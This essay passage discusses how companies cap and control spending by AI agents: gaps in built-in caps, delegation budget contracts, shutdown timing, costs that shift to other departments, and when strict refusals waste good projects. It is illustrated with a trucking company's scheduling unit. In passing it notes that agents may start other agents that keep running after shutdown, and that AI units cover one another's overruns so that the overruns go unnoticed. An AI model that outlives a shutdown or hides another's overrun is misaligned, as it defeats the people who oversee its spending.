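### Limits that really stop the spending

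An approver who refuses more money can still receive a larger bill if nothing stops an agent's spending in real time. In the survey that Plumb reports, 21 percent of enterprises had no such control and relied only on monitoring after the event, such as reading logs. Another 30 percent used caps built into their platforms, 25 percent had built their own gateways to intercept runaway agents, and about a quarter sent heavy work to cheaper models. Of enterprises with at least 10,000 employees, 18 percent had only after-the-event monitoring, compared with 23 percent of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample of this size.

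Built-in caps are also incomplete. Ye and Tan compared eight popular frameworks for building agents and found that all could limit an agent's running time and number of steps, but none let a company set a budget in money. An agent limited to 50 steps could run up a bill of $5 or $500, depending on how much it does at each step.

Delegation can also let a group of agents exceed its budget even when each agent stays within its own limit. Suppose an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens hands work to three others and gives each a limit of 40,000. Together, the three can use 120,000. Ye and Tan propose contracts in which the delegated budgets can't add up to more than the original, and in their experiments no group of agents broke this rule. In tasks where agents repeatedly revised their work, the contracts cut token use by 90 percent.

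Even an enforced limit may stop spending too late, because a system can count the tokens in a response only after producing it. If 50 agents are each in the middle of a 20,000-token response when the money runs out, the company could pay for a million tokens more than it meant to. Foster also points out that agents may start other agents that keep running after the first ones stop, so shutting down the first agent doesn't necessarily end the spending. He would prefer systems that predict an overrun and intervene before it happens.

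These controls matter most when an agent malfunctions. An agent stuck in a loop does no useful work, so stopping it is the easiest refusal, but a fifth of the surveyed companies couldn't stop one until they had read the logs.

A working stop control doesn't help the trucking company's director in the same way, because he could already deny the unit's request with one click. The control ends the spending, but it doesn't plan routes, bring back the planners or shorten the time needed to replace the unit, so a refusal still costs $960,000.

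A crude stop can add to that cost. Foster points out that ending an agent may throw away what it has learned and its unfinished plans. If the shutdown erased the scheduling unit's notes on building sites and delayed its return by three days, the company would lose another $288,000. Saving the notes regularly would avoid this loss, and keeping them in a form another system can read would also make the unit quicker to replace.

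### Where the spending goes when one channel closes

Units that lose one source of money often find another. When governments in Eastern Europe cut subsidies, many firms stopped paying their taxes and loans on time. A firm that withholds its taxes is in effect borrowing from the state without its consent, so the state could end a firm's subsidy and still be funding it through unpaid taxes.

Perotti's model, in which firms bet on a collective bailout, also shows how this can spread. When a government tightens bank credit, firms that haven't found better customers keep selling to ones that can't pay, in exchange for a promise to pay later. The unpaid bills endanger the sellers too, so the attempt to harden budgets makes a collective bailout more likely. Rogoff similarly argues that a government legally barred from raising money through inflation will be more tempted to use tariffs.

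A limit on tokens leaves many other kinds of spending unlimited. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, counts tokens as only the visible part of what a software agent costs. The company also pays for the agent's tools, the computers it uses to test its work, the employees who review that work and the repair of its mistakes. A cheaper model can raise the total if it needs more attempts and more checking.

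Suppose the trucking company enforces its cap and saves $40,000 of compute. The unit then sends its doubtful schedules to the two planners, whose overtime costs $25,000, and runs some calculations through the warehouse software, which adds $20,000 to another department's bill. The unit stays within its budget, but the company spends $5,000 more overall. The director would notice this if he tracked the full cost of each delivered load, though dividing overtime and shared software among deliveries takes some guesswork.

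AI units can also cover for one another. If one of the carrier's five regional units runs out of compute and the other four take its parcels, the overrun shows up only as a slight increase in each of their bills. The approver wouldn't want to forbid this sharing, because it makes each unit replaceable.

### When a strict limit stops the wrong work

An approver who could make every refusal credible might still not want to. Work often runs over budget because prices rose or the task proved harder than anyone could have known, and some of it is still worth finishing.

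Suppose a company makes 20 large investments that each need an unexpected second payment of $10 million. Fifteen are good projects that would be worth $26 million when finished, and five are poor ones that would be worth $15 million. If the company always refuses the second payment, it recovers $2 million from each good project instead of gaining $16 million by paying, so it gives up $210 million in total. Each poor project that it funds and finishes loses $5 million, counting the first payment. A strict policy would have to deter more than 42 poor projects to be worthwhile, and there are only five. With one good project and 19 poor ones, the company would give up $14 million by refusing but avoid losing $95 million, so it would be much better off with the strict policy.

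An approver usually doesn't know whether teams ask for more money because of real surprises or because they expect to get it, and he can't find out if he refuses every request. Past records can help him tell. If most of the projects that received a second payment turned out to be worth finishing, the teams were probably facing real surprises, and a harder budget constraint would mainly stop good work.

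A budget can allow in advance for some kinds of surprise. The trucking company could let its compute cap rise and fall with orders. If orders rose by 40 percent, the cap would go from $100,000 to $140,000, and the unit would get the extra $40,000 without asking. If orders were flat, it would get nothing extra, and the director would know that growth hadn't caused the overrun.

Orders are only one reason a unit might need more money. A closed motorway or a faulty update to the warehouse software could also double the work, and the company can't list every such event in advance. Rogoff's example is a monetary rule that the government may suspend in wartime, so somebody has to decide what counts as a war. The director will need some discretion for the same reason. If the basic mode works, he can let it plan the routes for a day or two while he finds out what happened to the money, and so decide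 more calmly.
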